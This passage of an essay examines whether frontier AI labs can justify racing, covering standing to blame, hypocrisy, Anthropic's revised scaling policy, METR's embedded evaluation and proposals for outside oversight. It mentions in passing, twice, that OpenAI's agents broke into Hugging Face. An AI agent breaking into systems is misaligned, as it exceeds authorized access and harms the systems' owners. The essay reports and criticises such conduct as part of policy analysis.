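A lab might try to silence the nurse too, by saying that she would race if she ran the company. Todd thinks this can mean two things. The lab may be criticizing her actual character, claiming that she cares no more about the danger than it does and has only lacked the opportunity to race. Or it may mean that anyone under such pressure would give in, in which case it is pleading that it is less to blame, and its point isn't about her in particular.

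Todd accepts that the charge against her character, if true, would cost her standing. He compares three shopkeepers who are all enraged to hear of a thief in their own shops. Simon shoplifts from others. Sebastian has often set out to, but each time his car broke down or the shop was closed. Samuel would love to, but has no car and no suitable shop within walking distance. They differ only in luck, and Todd thinks luck can't give one of them a right to indignation that the others lack.

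Isserow (2022), in *Subjunctive Hypocrisy*, disagrees about people like Samuel. She discusses Thomas Nagel's example of a man who leaves Germany on business in 1930 and lives harmlessly in Argentina, but would have become a concentration camp officer if he had stayed. If a hidden weakness like this removed standing, far too many people would lose it, since most of us can't be sure how we would have behaved. Isserow therefore thinks that a lack of commitment must have shown itself in some way before it counts against the critic, though not necessarily in the same act. A junior manager who makes sexist remarks lacks standing to blame his boss for passing over a woman for promotion, even if he has never decided a promotion himself.

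Isserow seems right about this, at least for the public. Hardly anyone knows what they would do with a frontier lab and a hundred billion dollars, and it would be absurd if this ignorance protected the people who have them from blame. Her view gives much less support to a small AI company that criticizes the leading labs for moving too fast while telling its investors that it will overtake them. The company may lack the chips to race, but what it tells investors already shows that it isn't committed to slowing down.

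### Doubts about standing

Some philosophers doubt that there is any such thing as standing to blame. A sceptic can agree that Jeff behaves badly but say that his only fault is failing to blame himself, and that he does nothing wrong in blaming Kate, who deserves it. Todd replies with the example of a colleague who never answers emails on time and never reproaches himself for it. This is annoying, but you are more annoyed when he scolds you for a late reply. He was already failing to blame himself before he scolded you, so Todd infers that the scolding must be objectionable in itself.

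The sceptic could answer that the scolding only makes the colleague's complacency more obvious. This is hard to settle by asking how annoyed we feel. The dispute matters in practice, though, because a rule that silenced everyone involved in the race would silence most of the people who understand it. Hubinger was still working at Anthropic when he said publicly how likely he thought it was that AI would kill everyone, and the public was better off for hearing it from him. If a theory of standing implied that he should have kept quiet, that would be a good reason to reject the theory.

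They don't imply it, because they are about blame, and Hubinger was mostly giving an estimate.

### Does an argument need standing?

A critic's lack of standing matters less than people often suppose. Snedegar describes the view of the legal philosopher Ori Herstein, who holds that blame contains demands to apologize, feel remorse and repent. A demand gives you what Herstein calls a directive reason, which is a reason to do something because the speaker has told you to. If the speaker lacks standing, you may deflect that reason by leaving it out when you decide what to do, but you can't ignore the reasons you already had. If you hurt someone, you still owe her an apology, even if the person pointing it out has done worse.

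If Anthropic tells OpenAI to slow down, OpenAI may decide that an instruction from Anthropic carries no weight. But OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and it doesn't yet know how to align much more capable models. Both facts are reasons for caution regardless of what Anthropic says.

An argument consists mostly of such independent reasons, so it seldom needs standing. In a 1940 film that Todd quotes, Thomas Edison tells a workman that a spring is too strong to work. When the workman challenges him to make a better one, Edison replies that a fellow can tell a bad egg without being able to lay one. The philosopher Peter Singer argues that we should all give at least a tenth of our salaries to charity. When another philosopher, Neal Tognazzini, mentioned this to his partner, she asked whether Singer gave that much himself, which he does. The question was natural because Singer's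 claim can sound like blame. But even someone who gives nothing can say that we all ought to give a tenth, provided he makes clear that he isn't blaming anybody.

A frontier lab can do at least five things when it talks about the race, and its own racing affects them differently.

| What the lab does | Example | What its own racing changes |
|---|---|---|
| Asserts | "If one lab stops, the rest will carry on." | Nothing about whether it is true |
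| Warns | "This technology could kill people." | How far people believe it, and how strong its duty to warn is |
| Blames | "Our rival is reckless." | Whether the rival may dismiss it |
| Demands | "Our rival must slow down." | Whether the rival may ignore the instruction |
| Justifies | "We may race because our rival will." | Whether the defence succeeds at all |

A lab needs only evidence to assert that racing is unavoidable. Its interest in the answer is a reason to check that evidence carefully, but good evidence can remove this worry about reliability. But when someone challenges a critic's standing to blame, more proof that the person being blamed did wrong does not answer the challenge.

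Warning people of a danger is closer to a duty than a privilege, and those who helped create the danger don't lose the right to do it. Someone who has started a fire has more reason than anyone to raise the alarm. If he is still adding fuel, people should get out and somebody should stop him. His conduct may make them wonder whether he believes his own warning. But a company that says its product might kill people is speaking against its commercial interest, at least if investors take it literally. Some critics suspect that such warnings are really advertisements for the product's power. The best way to judge a warning is by the evidence of danger, which doesn't depend on the company's motives.

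Standing matters most when a lab blames others or makes demands of them, and labs often do both implicitly. A lab that says the world is safer with it in the lead implies that its competitors are worse, and those competitors are entitled to ask whether it is any better.

A request to a government differs from a demand made to a rival because the government already has the authority to regulate, so the lab doesn't have to claim any. A minister should check whether the proposed rule happens to suit the lab that proposed it, but if the rule would make people safer, the lab's conduct, even if hypocritical, is no reason to reject it.

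Speakers don't need standing to make an argument unless they are using it to justify their own conduct. When a lab defends its conduct by pointing to its rivals', the argument is partly about the lab's own choices, and under Cohen's interpersonal test the people it endangers may ask it to account for those choices.

### How fast Anthropic was going

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to slow down. Less than two months later, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, reported on how fast his own company, Anthropic, had been moving. METR's staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October, at the company's invitation. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan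 and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier.

The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many ability tests into one score. METR compared the score's rate of increase since October 2025 with its rate between March 2024 and October 2025.

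| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. It offered two explanations for the lower estimate of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. The tests consist mostly of well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and nobody knows whether Anthropic's models have improved as quickly at messier work.

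METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR tentatively guessed that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. METR found no obvious bottleneck to a further speed-up over the next year.

The public can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. A lab worried about a race ought to withhold such information, but a lab trying to win one would too.

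None of this proves that Amodei is a hypocrite. The year that METR measured was almost over when he called for a slowdown, and he had asked for joint limits without promising that Anthropic would slow down alone. The estimate also compares Anthropic only with its own past, while Snedegar's comparison would require knowing whether the company was moving faster than OpenAI.

The finding is more awkward for Anthropic if standing depends on commitment. Amodei wrote in September that using AI to build the next generation of AI should go ahead "very carefully, if at all". According to METR, Anthropic was already doing a great deal of this, and it was probably the main reason the company had sped up. Anthropic may have been careful, but having sped up that year itself, it has little standing to blame a rival for hurrying.

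Anthropic's credibility as a source is also affected by METR's judgment, reported by Chan and Huamani, that the company's public risk report from August understated the acceleration then under way. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. People who rely on a lab's warnings need to know that it will report bad news about itself as promptly as bad news about AI in general. In Anthropic's favour, the public learned of the understatement because the company had given METR access.

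### The reply from Beijing

China's government criticized the calls for a slowdown. A TechRadar article of 14 September, which shares the title *Pacing the Frontier* with the lab employees' statement, used the phrase "Cold War tactic" in its headline to sum up the Chinese view. Beijing's own words in the article were "fearmongering" and "Cold War playbook". Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition would disrupt the global governance of AI and serve nobody's interests.

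This response combines two objections. The charge of fearmongering is a factual claim that the speaker exaggerates the danger. It needs evidence, and the break-in at Hugging Face counts against it. The remark about the Cold War is about who is speaking and why. Amodei had written that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world, and that democracies could slow down only as far as their lead allowed. A listener in Beijing could reasonably take this as a request that China stay behind.

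Chinese developers may therefore deflect the demand because it comes from competitors who want to stay ahead of them, but they can't dismiss the danger for that reason. If a model trained in Shanghai is as hard to control as one trained in San Francisco, its developers have the same reason for caution whether or not an American company has pointed it out. American labs can likewise deflect Guo's complaint about malicious competition, because China is pushing its own AI industry hard.

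The American government didn't help the labs' case. The same article quotes President Trump as saying "whoever wins AI, wins". An American company that asks China for restraint can't promise its own government will show restraint too. John Strand, who owns a security firm, told TechRadar that slowing down works only if each side believes the other will do it too. Amodei may be sincere, but a Chinese official has to judge the intentions of the United States as a whole.

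### Voting for a tax you don't yet pay

The labs have a good answer to the charge of hypocrisy. Someone can consistently favour a rule that would bind everyone without following it alone. A rich woman who votes to raise the top rate of income tax doesn't usually send the government the difference, and few people think she ought to. She believes everyone in her position should pay more together, and she isn't breaking that rule, because nobody has adopted it yet.

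Thomas Nagel argued that it can be right to make people contribute to a cause even if they would do nothing wrong by declining to give. A tax spares each contributor from being the only one who pays, and it raises enough money to be worth the trouble. A lab can make the same argument for a common limit on speed. The lab practises neither joint nor unilateral restraint, but it has recommended only joint restraint to others, and it can't do that by itself.

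How good an excuse this answer is depends partly on what one person's contribution would achieve alone. Suppose a thousand rich people would each pay £10,000 under the new tax, raising £10 million. If the money is for a hospital that costs the full £10 million, one person's £10,000 builds nothing. If it is for food, £10,000 feeds a thousandth as many people, and each of them benefits just as much. The race looks more like the food case, because in Gan's model a lab that slowed alone achieved nearly its share of the joint benefit. A lab can still say that slowing alone would be too great a sacrifice.

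The comparison is also too favourable to the labs. The rich woman who keeps her money is only declining to help, and she doesn't make her neighbours keep theirs, whereas a lab's speed gives its rivals a reason to hurry. A closer comparison would be a factory owner who supports a ban on dumping waste in the river but keeps dumping until parliament passes it. He may be right that clean production would ruin him while his competitors carry on dumping, but the people downstream would still want to know why he hadn't at least cut back.

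When a rich woman votes for a tax that would cost her money, her vote is evidence that she is sincere. A leading AI lab's support for a limit on AI development is much weaker evidence of sincerity, because the lab could benefit from the limit. If a law held everyone to the same pace, the leader would keep its lead and spend less to defend it. The law could still be a good one, but a leading lab needs to offer better proof of sincerity than its willingness to be regulated.

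We would stop believing the rich woman if she gave money to a campaign against the tax, or supported the tax in general but found a fatal flaw in every actual bill. We would also doubt her if she moved her savings abroad once it passed. A sincere lab likewise has to support rules that legislators might adopt, including some it would have written differently, and must not pay others to defeat them. It should say what it would do if its rivals agreed, and let outsiders check that it did so.

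Sincerity also limits what she can say in the meantime. She can tell her rich neighbours that they should all pay more, but if she calls them greedy for keeping their money, she gives up her own defence, since she is keeping hers. A lab that relies on the same defence can argue for a common limit, but it can't call its rivals reckless merely for moving as fast as it has chosen to move.

She also can't treat the absence of the tax as a reason to give nothing. Cohen made this point in *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000), which examines the excuses of wealthy people who believe in equality. Someone who won't give even a small sum that would do obvious good and that she would hardly miss begins to look as if she doesn't hold the belief. Labs can also show that they mean what they say without giving up much, for example by promising, as Amodei did, to admit outside evaluators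 whatever their competitors do. A lab would be more convincing still if it asked for a common limit while it was in second place, or supported one that allowed its rivals to catch up.

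## What justification the labs owe instead

Like the neighbors of a chemical plant, the people a frontier lab puts at risk can ask for more than sincerity. They can ask what could go wrong, what safer ways of working the lab has rejected, and who could make it stop. "Others would do it anyway" does not fully answer any of these questions.

### Principles nobody could reasonably reject

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) can help us work out what a full answer would contain. Scanlon argues that an act is wrong if it breaks any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced agreement. To test a principle, we ask who would have the strongest objection to it, and whether anyone would have a stronger objection to the alternatives. Scanlon compares these objections one person at a time and doesn't add them up. In his example,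 a television technician is trapped under equipment that gives him painful electric shocks, and rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match that millions are watching. Scanlon thinks the rescuers should free him at once, because no viewer would lose anything comparable.

This method works poorly for risks spread thinly over many people, since each person's share may be tiny, but a catastrophe that kills everyone is not spread thinly. If a lab's speed makes such a catastrophe one percentage point more likely, each person's chance of dying also rises by one point. That is roughly an American's lifetime risk of dying in a road accident, which people accept partly because they use the roads and can vote on the rules.

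Anyone at risk could reasonably reject a principle that lets a company expose people to a serious risk of death whenever it believes a competitor would do so anyway. The principle doesn't require the company to check its belief, and if every company followed it, the danger would last as long as each believed the others would create it anyway. The company can object that it would lose money or its leading position under a stricter rule, but those losses are much less serious than the loss of a person's life.

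A flat ban on imposing such risks, whatever anyone else does, is also open to objection, most strongly from the public. If a careful lab really did halve the danger, the ban would leave people less safe. They would have less reason to reject a principle that lets a company continue only if this leaves them safer than its other options would. The principle would also require the company to do what it can to test that claim and to end the situation that makes it true.

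Scanlon's theory concerns what kind of reasons are owed. Stephen Darwall, in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), explains why the people affected may insist on them. He compares two ways of getting someone to take his foot off yours. You might point out that there would be less pain in the world if he moved, which is a reason any passer-by could give him. Or you might tell him to get off your foot, relying on your own authority to demand it. A lab that talks only about reducing the world's total risk gives the first kind of reason, but it doesn't answer the people it puts at risk, who have the authority to demand a justification.

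The philosopher Rainer Forst argues in *The Right to Justification* that such reasons must be reciprocal and general. Reciprocity means that nobody may claim an exemption they refuse to others, so a lab that races because its rival might win has to accept the same argument from the rival. This is close to Cohen's demand for a comprehensive justification. Generality means that everybody affected could share the reasons, including someone in Lagos or Chengdu who doesn't care whether an American company stays ahead.

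### What a lab would have to add

For the race argument to justify a lab's conduct to the people it puts at risk, the lab would have to do seven things.

1. Say what its options are, including those it refuses.
2. Give evidence of what its rivals would do if it slowed down.
3. Promise to slow down if named rivals do, on published terms that outsiders can check.
4. Work to end the situation that makes racing seem necessary.
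5. Go no faster than that situation requires.
6. Answer to an outside authority.
7. Acknowledge the harm it does, and repair it.

To show that racing is the safest option, a lab must say what the alternatives are, including those between full speed and bankruptcy. It must also give evidence of how rivals would respond if it slowed down, because evidence that they are close behind shows only that they could overtake it.

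Philosopher Joel Feinberg's example of the hiker who breaks into a cabin during a blizzard helps explain several of the other demands. The hiker may burn the firewood but not take the silver, and he should leave when the storm ends. Feinberg thought he still owed the owner compensation, although he had done nothing wrong. A lab has heavier duties than the hiker because it can help end the race and makes money while taking part in it. That profit is a good reason for somebody else to judge whether the pressure to race is as strong as the lab believes.

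### A promise that rivals can set off

If two labs each promise to slow down once the other has done so, both can keep their promises without ever slowing down. A better promise takes effect once enough others have signed it. Under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, American states agree to give their presidential electors to the winner of the national vote, but only once states with a majority of the electors have joined, so a state gives up nothing by joining early. A lab could similarly publish a limit on the computing power it spends on making models more capable, and name the rivals whose signatures would bring the limit into force. It would also have to say who would check compliance and when the promise would lapse.

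In a prisoner's dilemma, each lab could still gain by cheating once the limit was in force, so a lot depends on how quickly the others would notice. With the scores used earlier, a lab that keeps the agreement gets 2 points in every period. A cheat gets 3 points until the others notice, and 1 point in each later period, when everyone is racing again. If a lab gives each period δ times the weight of the one before, keeping the agreement is at least as good when

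2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. If inspectors check every month rather than every year, the periods are shorter, so δ is closer to 1 and cheating is less attractive. But a lab that expects to win before the next inspection has no later periods to lose. An agreement is therefore weakest near the end of a race, which is a good reason to have inspectors working inside the labs all the time.

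### Are results enough?

A consequentialist may think most of these demands are misplaced. On this view, if a lab's racing makes everyone safer, the public already has what matters, and explanations are worth giving only when they improve the outcome. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick even thought it could sometimes be right to do in private what it would be wrong to recommend in public.

This reply is strongest where publication itself does harm, as when a report on how a lab speeds up its research would help other labs do the same. But the public can't see which labs are reducing the danger. Suppose half of the labs that say they reduce it really do, and that an outside review would pass 90% of those and 30% of the rest. A lab that passed would have a 75% chance of being one that reduces the danger, while a lab that failed would have only a 12.5% chance. A consequentialist who doesn't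 work for a lab should want that review. The vaccine experiments give her another reason to want it, since people act on the replacement excuse even when they disapprove of what they are doing.

The two views differ if a lab refuses every check and everything turns out well. Someone who counts only actual results has nothing to complain about. On Scanlon's view, the lab has still wronged the people it exposed to risk, much as a drunk driver wrongs other people on the road even if he gets home without hitting anyone.

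### When the law gets in the way

American company law generally lets directors choose an expensive pause, though a lab might say that its shareholders won't allow some of these steps. Courts seldom overturn a decision that informed directors made in good faith. OpenAI and Anthropic are also public benefit corporations.

Security law is a more serious obstacle. A lab can't publish classified information, and the best evidence about Chinese developers may come from intelligence agencies. The lab can still show this evidence to reviewers with security clearance, and tell the public that it has withheld something and why.

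Competition law may stop rivals from agreeing to limit their output. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. But companies can ask the US Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a planned agreement. A lab that cites competition law should tell the public whether it has asked and what answer it received. If the law does forbid a step, the lab should take the closest lawful alternative and press for a change in the law.

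### How Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

Anthropic once made a promise that did not depend on its rivals. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework that required stricter safeguards at higher levels of AI capability. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research institute GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels".

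The company replaced that commitment on 24 February 2026. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the old policy limited the risk from the company's own models "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". Anthropic argues that society cares about the total risk. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from more ambitious measures for the whole industry, which the company "cannot commit to following" alone.

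Anthropic (2026) also gave more practical reasons when it announced the change. Its test results had become ambiguous. The models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but longer laboratory trials had not shown that it was high, and newer models were out before the trials ended. The federal government had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth. One company might also be unable to build some of the safeguards alone. The research organization RAND had described the highest standard of security for model weights as "currently not possible", and thought that meeting it would probably require help from the national security agencies.

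Anthropic says it could have kept the old promise on paper by defining the higher safeguards so loosely that it could easily meet them. Changing the policy openly was more honest. The old policy had also done some good. It pushed the company to build better filters against requests for help with biological weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. But rivals may also follow a lab when it weakens its commitments.

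The timing is harder to defend. Anthropic says it recognized from the start that some of the later safeguards might be impossible to achieve alone, so it made the promise knowing it might have to choose between keeping it and remaining competitive. In the new policy, Anthropic also admits that the situation it fears, in which one lab pauses for safety while the others press on, "has not yet arisen". It therefore withdrew the promise because of a necessity it expected but had not yet faced. People who had trusted the company because of that promise lost it shortly before it was likely to become difficult to keep.

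The change also moved Anthropic towards the consequentialist's side of the argument. Anthropic had promised not to expose people to more than a set level of risk. It now says it aims for its models to do the world more good than harm.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic replaced the old pledge with three promises that depend on what its competitors do. The wording below follows an appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

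| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay as needed unless it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
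| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It would also use the term if AI progress had roughly doubled in speed, plausibly because AI was doing much of the research, and seemed likely to accelerate further. The second condition matters more now that METR has found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

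None of the three promises applies to the race as labs usually describe it, in which several companies are level and at least one is careless. One careless competitor with a highly capable model cancels the promise in the middle row, even if all the others are cautious. Since April the policy has also said that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases, but the company described this addition as mostly a clarification. The promises also concern safeguards rather than speed, so the appendix would not require Anthropic to slow down even if every rival halved its pace.

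Outsiders would struggle to enforce any of this. Anthropic judges the evidence itself, and expects that it often won't have enough information to know whether one of the situations applies. Its board can change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission. The company doesn't have to publish a change until the day it takes effect. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July.

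In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. But OpenAI would decide which projects qualified, and it has not publicly said that any of its rivals does. Under the safety framework it published in April 2025, OpenAI might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework likewise made some safeguards depend on whether others adopted similar ones. In these frameworks, the companies explained how they might respond to a careless rival but said much less about what they would do if their rivals slowed down.

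Another part of Anthropic's policy comes closer to what the public could fairly ask for. It applies if the company concludes that the industry is imposing a high level of risk and defends its own work partly by arguing that it adds little to the risk from everyone else. Anthropic must then publish a comparison with its competitors and explain how this affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. If the argument played a major part in the decision, the board and the trust must approve the report.

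This procedure for making the race argument in public is a real improvement on a sentence in an essay. But it requires Anthropic to describe the benefits of continuing, and not what would happen if it slowed down or how its speed affects its rivals. In a footnote, Anthropic refers to the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The companies that build those systems could avoid posing those risks, and Anthropic can influence how fast those companies move.

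### Six weeks and fourteen days

In September, Amodei proposed a three-step plan for slowing frontier AI development. First, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI could advance unchecked. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify compliance. He said the steps need not happen strictly in that order. Only the first step bound Anthropic regardless of what its rivals did.

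The company went a little further on 30 November. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. No incident had forced the delay. Anthropic also said that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make later models more capable.

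Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because, he said, American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The AI Futures Project tried to estimate how much time would be gained by these steps and by the longer waiting period that Amodei wants the law to require. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the median results.

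| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the takeoff | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months later |

These figures come from the group's own model and have wide ranges, and Lifland thinks the top one is slightly too low. The top figure is small because the lab's other research continues during the delay. The mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14 days, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that 85 would have been a better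 figure than 50.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the six weeks were a real pause, since Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and be using its chips for the next stage of work. Another commenter thought critics were overlooking more demanding steps, such as moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety. Evaluators inside the company could check both points.

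In November, Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic's good influence on other labs "still works to some extent" when a company isn't leading, though less powerfully. If so, Anthropic's own account of its purpose doesn't require it to be first. To justify leading, it would have to show that the benefit of the extra influence outweighs the harm of speeding up the whole field.

Lifland proposes a stricter way to go no faster than necessary. The United States would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American labs would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and they would then go as slowly as they could without losing. This resembles the rule that someone who starts a fight must withdraw before claiming self-defence. Lifland and Amodei disagree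 mainly about how long alignment will take. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so a deal with China is probably essential.

### Who can look and who can say no

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study or test AI. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

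Anthropic compared its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. But a bank examiner works for an authority that can order the bank to change what it is doing, while METR can still only publish its findings. Publication is valuable, and METR has already used it to criticize Anthropic, but a lab can read such a report and carry on as before without breaking any rule.

The White House Accord, signed on 29 September, has the same weakness. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists six companies that signed it: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes its main terms: each company would set up strong internal controls, hire an independent auditor to assess them, and have a committee of its own board consider the auditor's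 reports. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and spoke of a committee of about ten people to oversee the whole enterprise. According to the accord's text, it may "over time" make sense to turn these steps into law.

An auditor who reports to the board can discover that a company is breaking its own rules, but the company still writes those rules. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Less than two weeks earlier, Karpf had asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. The accord also sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects it to have no effect on the race.

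Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. China, the United States, Google and Meta did not sign.

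Amodei's November legislative proposals would create the authority that these agreements lack. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and government agencies or licensed organizations would conduct mandatory tests. The government could also block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public were unacceptable. Lifland supports this power, though he expects officials to face contested judgements because the science of measuring risk is still poor. He thinks leaving those judgements to officials is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work.

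On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

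Some California courts decide whether a practice is unfair by weighing the harm it does against the company's reasons for it. Each lab in the lawsuit has four rivals as co-defendants, and the same court could order all of them to stop. The argument that rivals would do it anyway would therefore apply only to developers outside the case, such as those in China.

The groups may well lose. Under California's main statute on unfair competition, private plaintiffs generally have to show that they have lost money or property, which is difficult when the worst harm hasn't happened yet. A judge may also think a decision this large belongs to Congress. Even if the groups won, executives who saw their warnings used against them might stop giving any. A law that required labs to disclose serious risks would reduce that danger, since staying silent could then hurt them as much as speaking openly.

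### Admitting harm and paying for it

Anthropic's constitution for Claude admits more openly than most company documents that the race affects how the company builds AI. It says that competition, limited time and immature science shape the company's work. In it, Anthropic even apologizes to its models in case it has already harmed or wronged them, but it makes no similar apology to the people whom the race puts at risk. In its scaling policy, Anthropic does at least promise them that it will acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total risk because of rivals' models.

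On repair, Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that new AI laws should not weaken existing liability, and that following them should not protect a company from being sued. Companies would pay for the harm they caused when they failed to take reasonable care. That is a welcome position from a company that could expect to be sued. But it would leave people without compensation if a lab took reasonable care and its model hurt them anyway. The damage from a serious accident could also exceed everything the lab owns.

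American nuclear operators, who face a version of this problem, carry insurance, and if any reactor has an accident that exceeds its coverage, all of them must contribute to a common fund. A similar fund for AI could pay victims without making them prove fault. It would also give each lab a financial reason to worry about its competitors' carelessness, which might make labs more willing to accept common rules. But no fund could compensate for a catastrophe that killed most of the people entitled to claim from it, so this can only supplement the other demands.

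### How the labs compare

The evidence is much fuller for Anthropic and OpenAI than for Google DeepMind or SpaceXAI. The table gives a judgement on each demand as of early December 2026.

| What a lab owes | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| An account of its options | Partly met: it explains why it won't stop, but not what a longer pause would do | Mostly unmet | Little evidence |
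| Evidence about rivals | Partly met: it says how close they are, but not how they would respond | Mostly unmet | Little evidence |
| A conditional commitment | Partly met: covers safeguards but not speed | Partly met: an old promise with vague terms | Mostly unmet: Google tied some safeguards to what others do |
| Effort to end the necessity | Largely met: it supports binding laws and opposes broad limits on state laws | Partly met: it backs a slowdown, but has lobbied against state laws | Partly met: both companies' AI leaders endorsed a slowdown |
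| No more speed than necessary | Mostly unmet: small delays during a rapid acceleration | Partly met: two short pauses | Little evidence |
| Answering to an outside authority | Partly met: evaluators can publish but not stop it | Partly met: the same, with more limits on publishing | Mostly unmet: both signed the Accord |
| Acknowledgement and repair | Partly met: admits the effects of competition and accepts liability for fault | Partly met: it disclosed its agents' break-ins | Little evidence |

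Some of these gaps would be hard to close. A lab that slowed by a year while its rivals carried on might never catch up, and no lab can create a regulator by itself. The missing conditional commitment would be easier to supply. None of the four appears to have published the terms on which it would slow down if the others did, although such a promise would require almost nothing of a lab until its rivals signed it.
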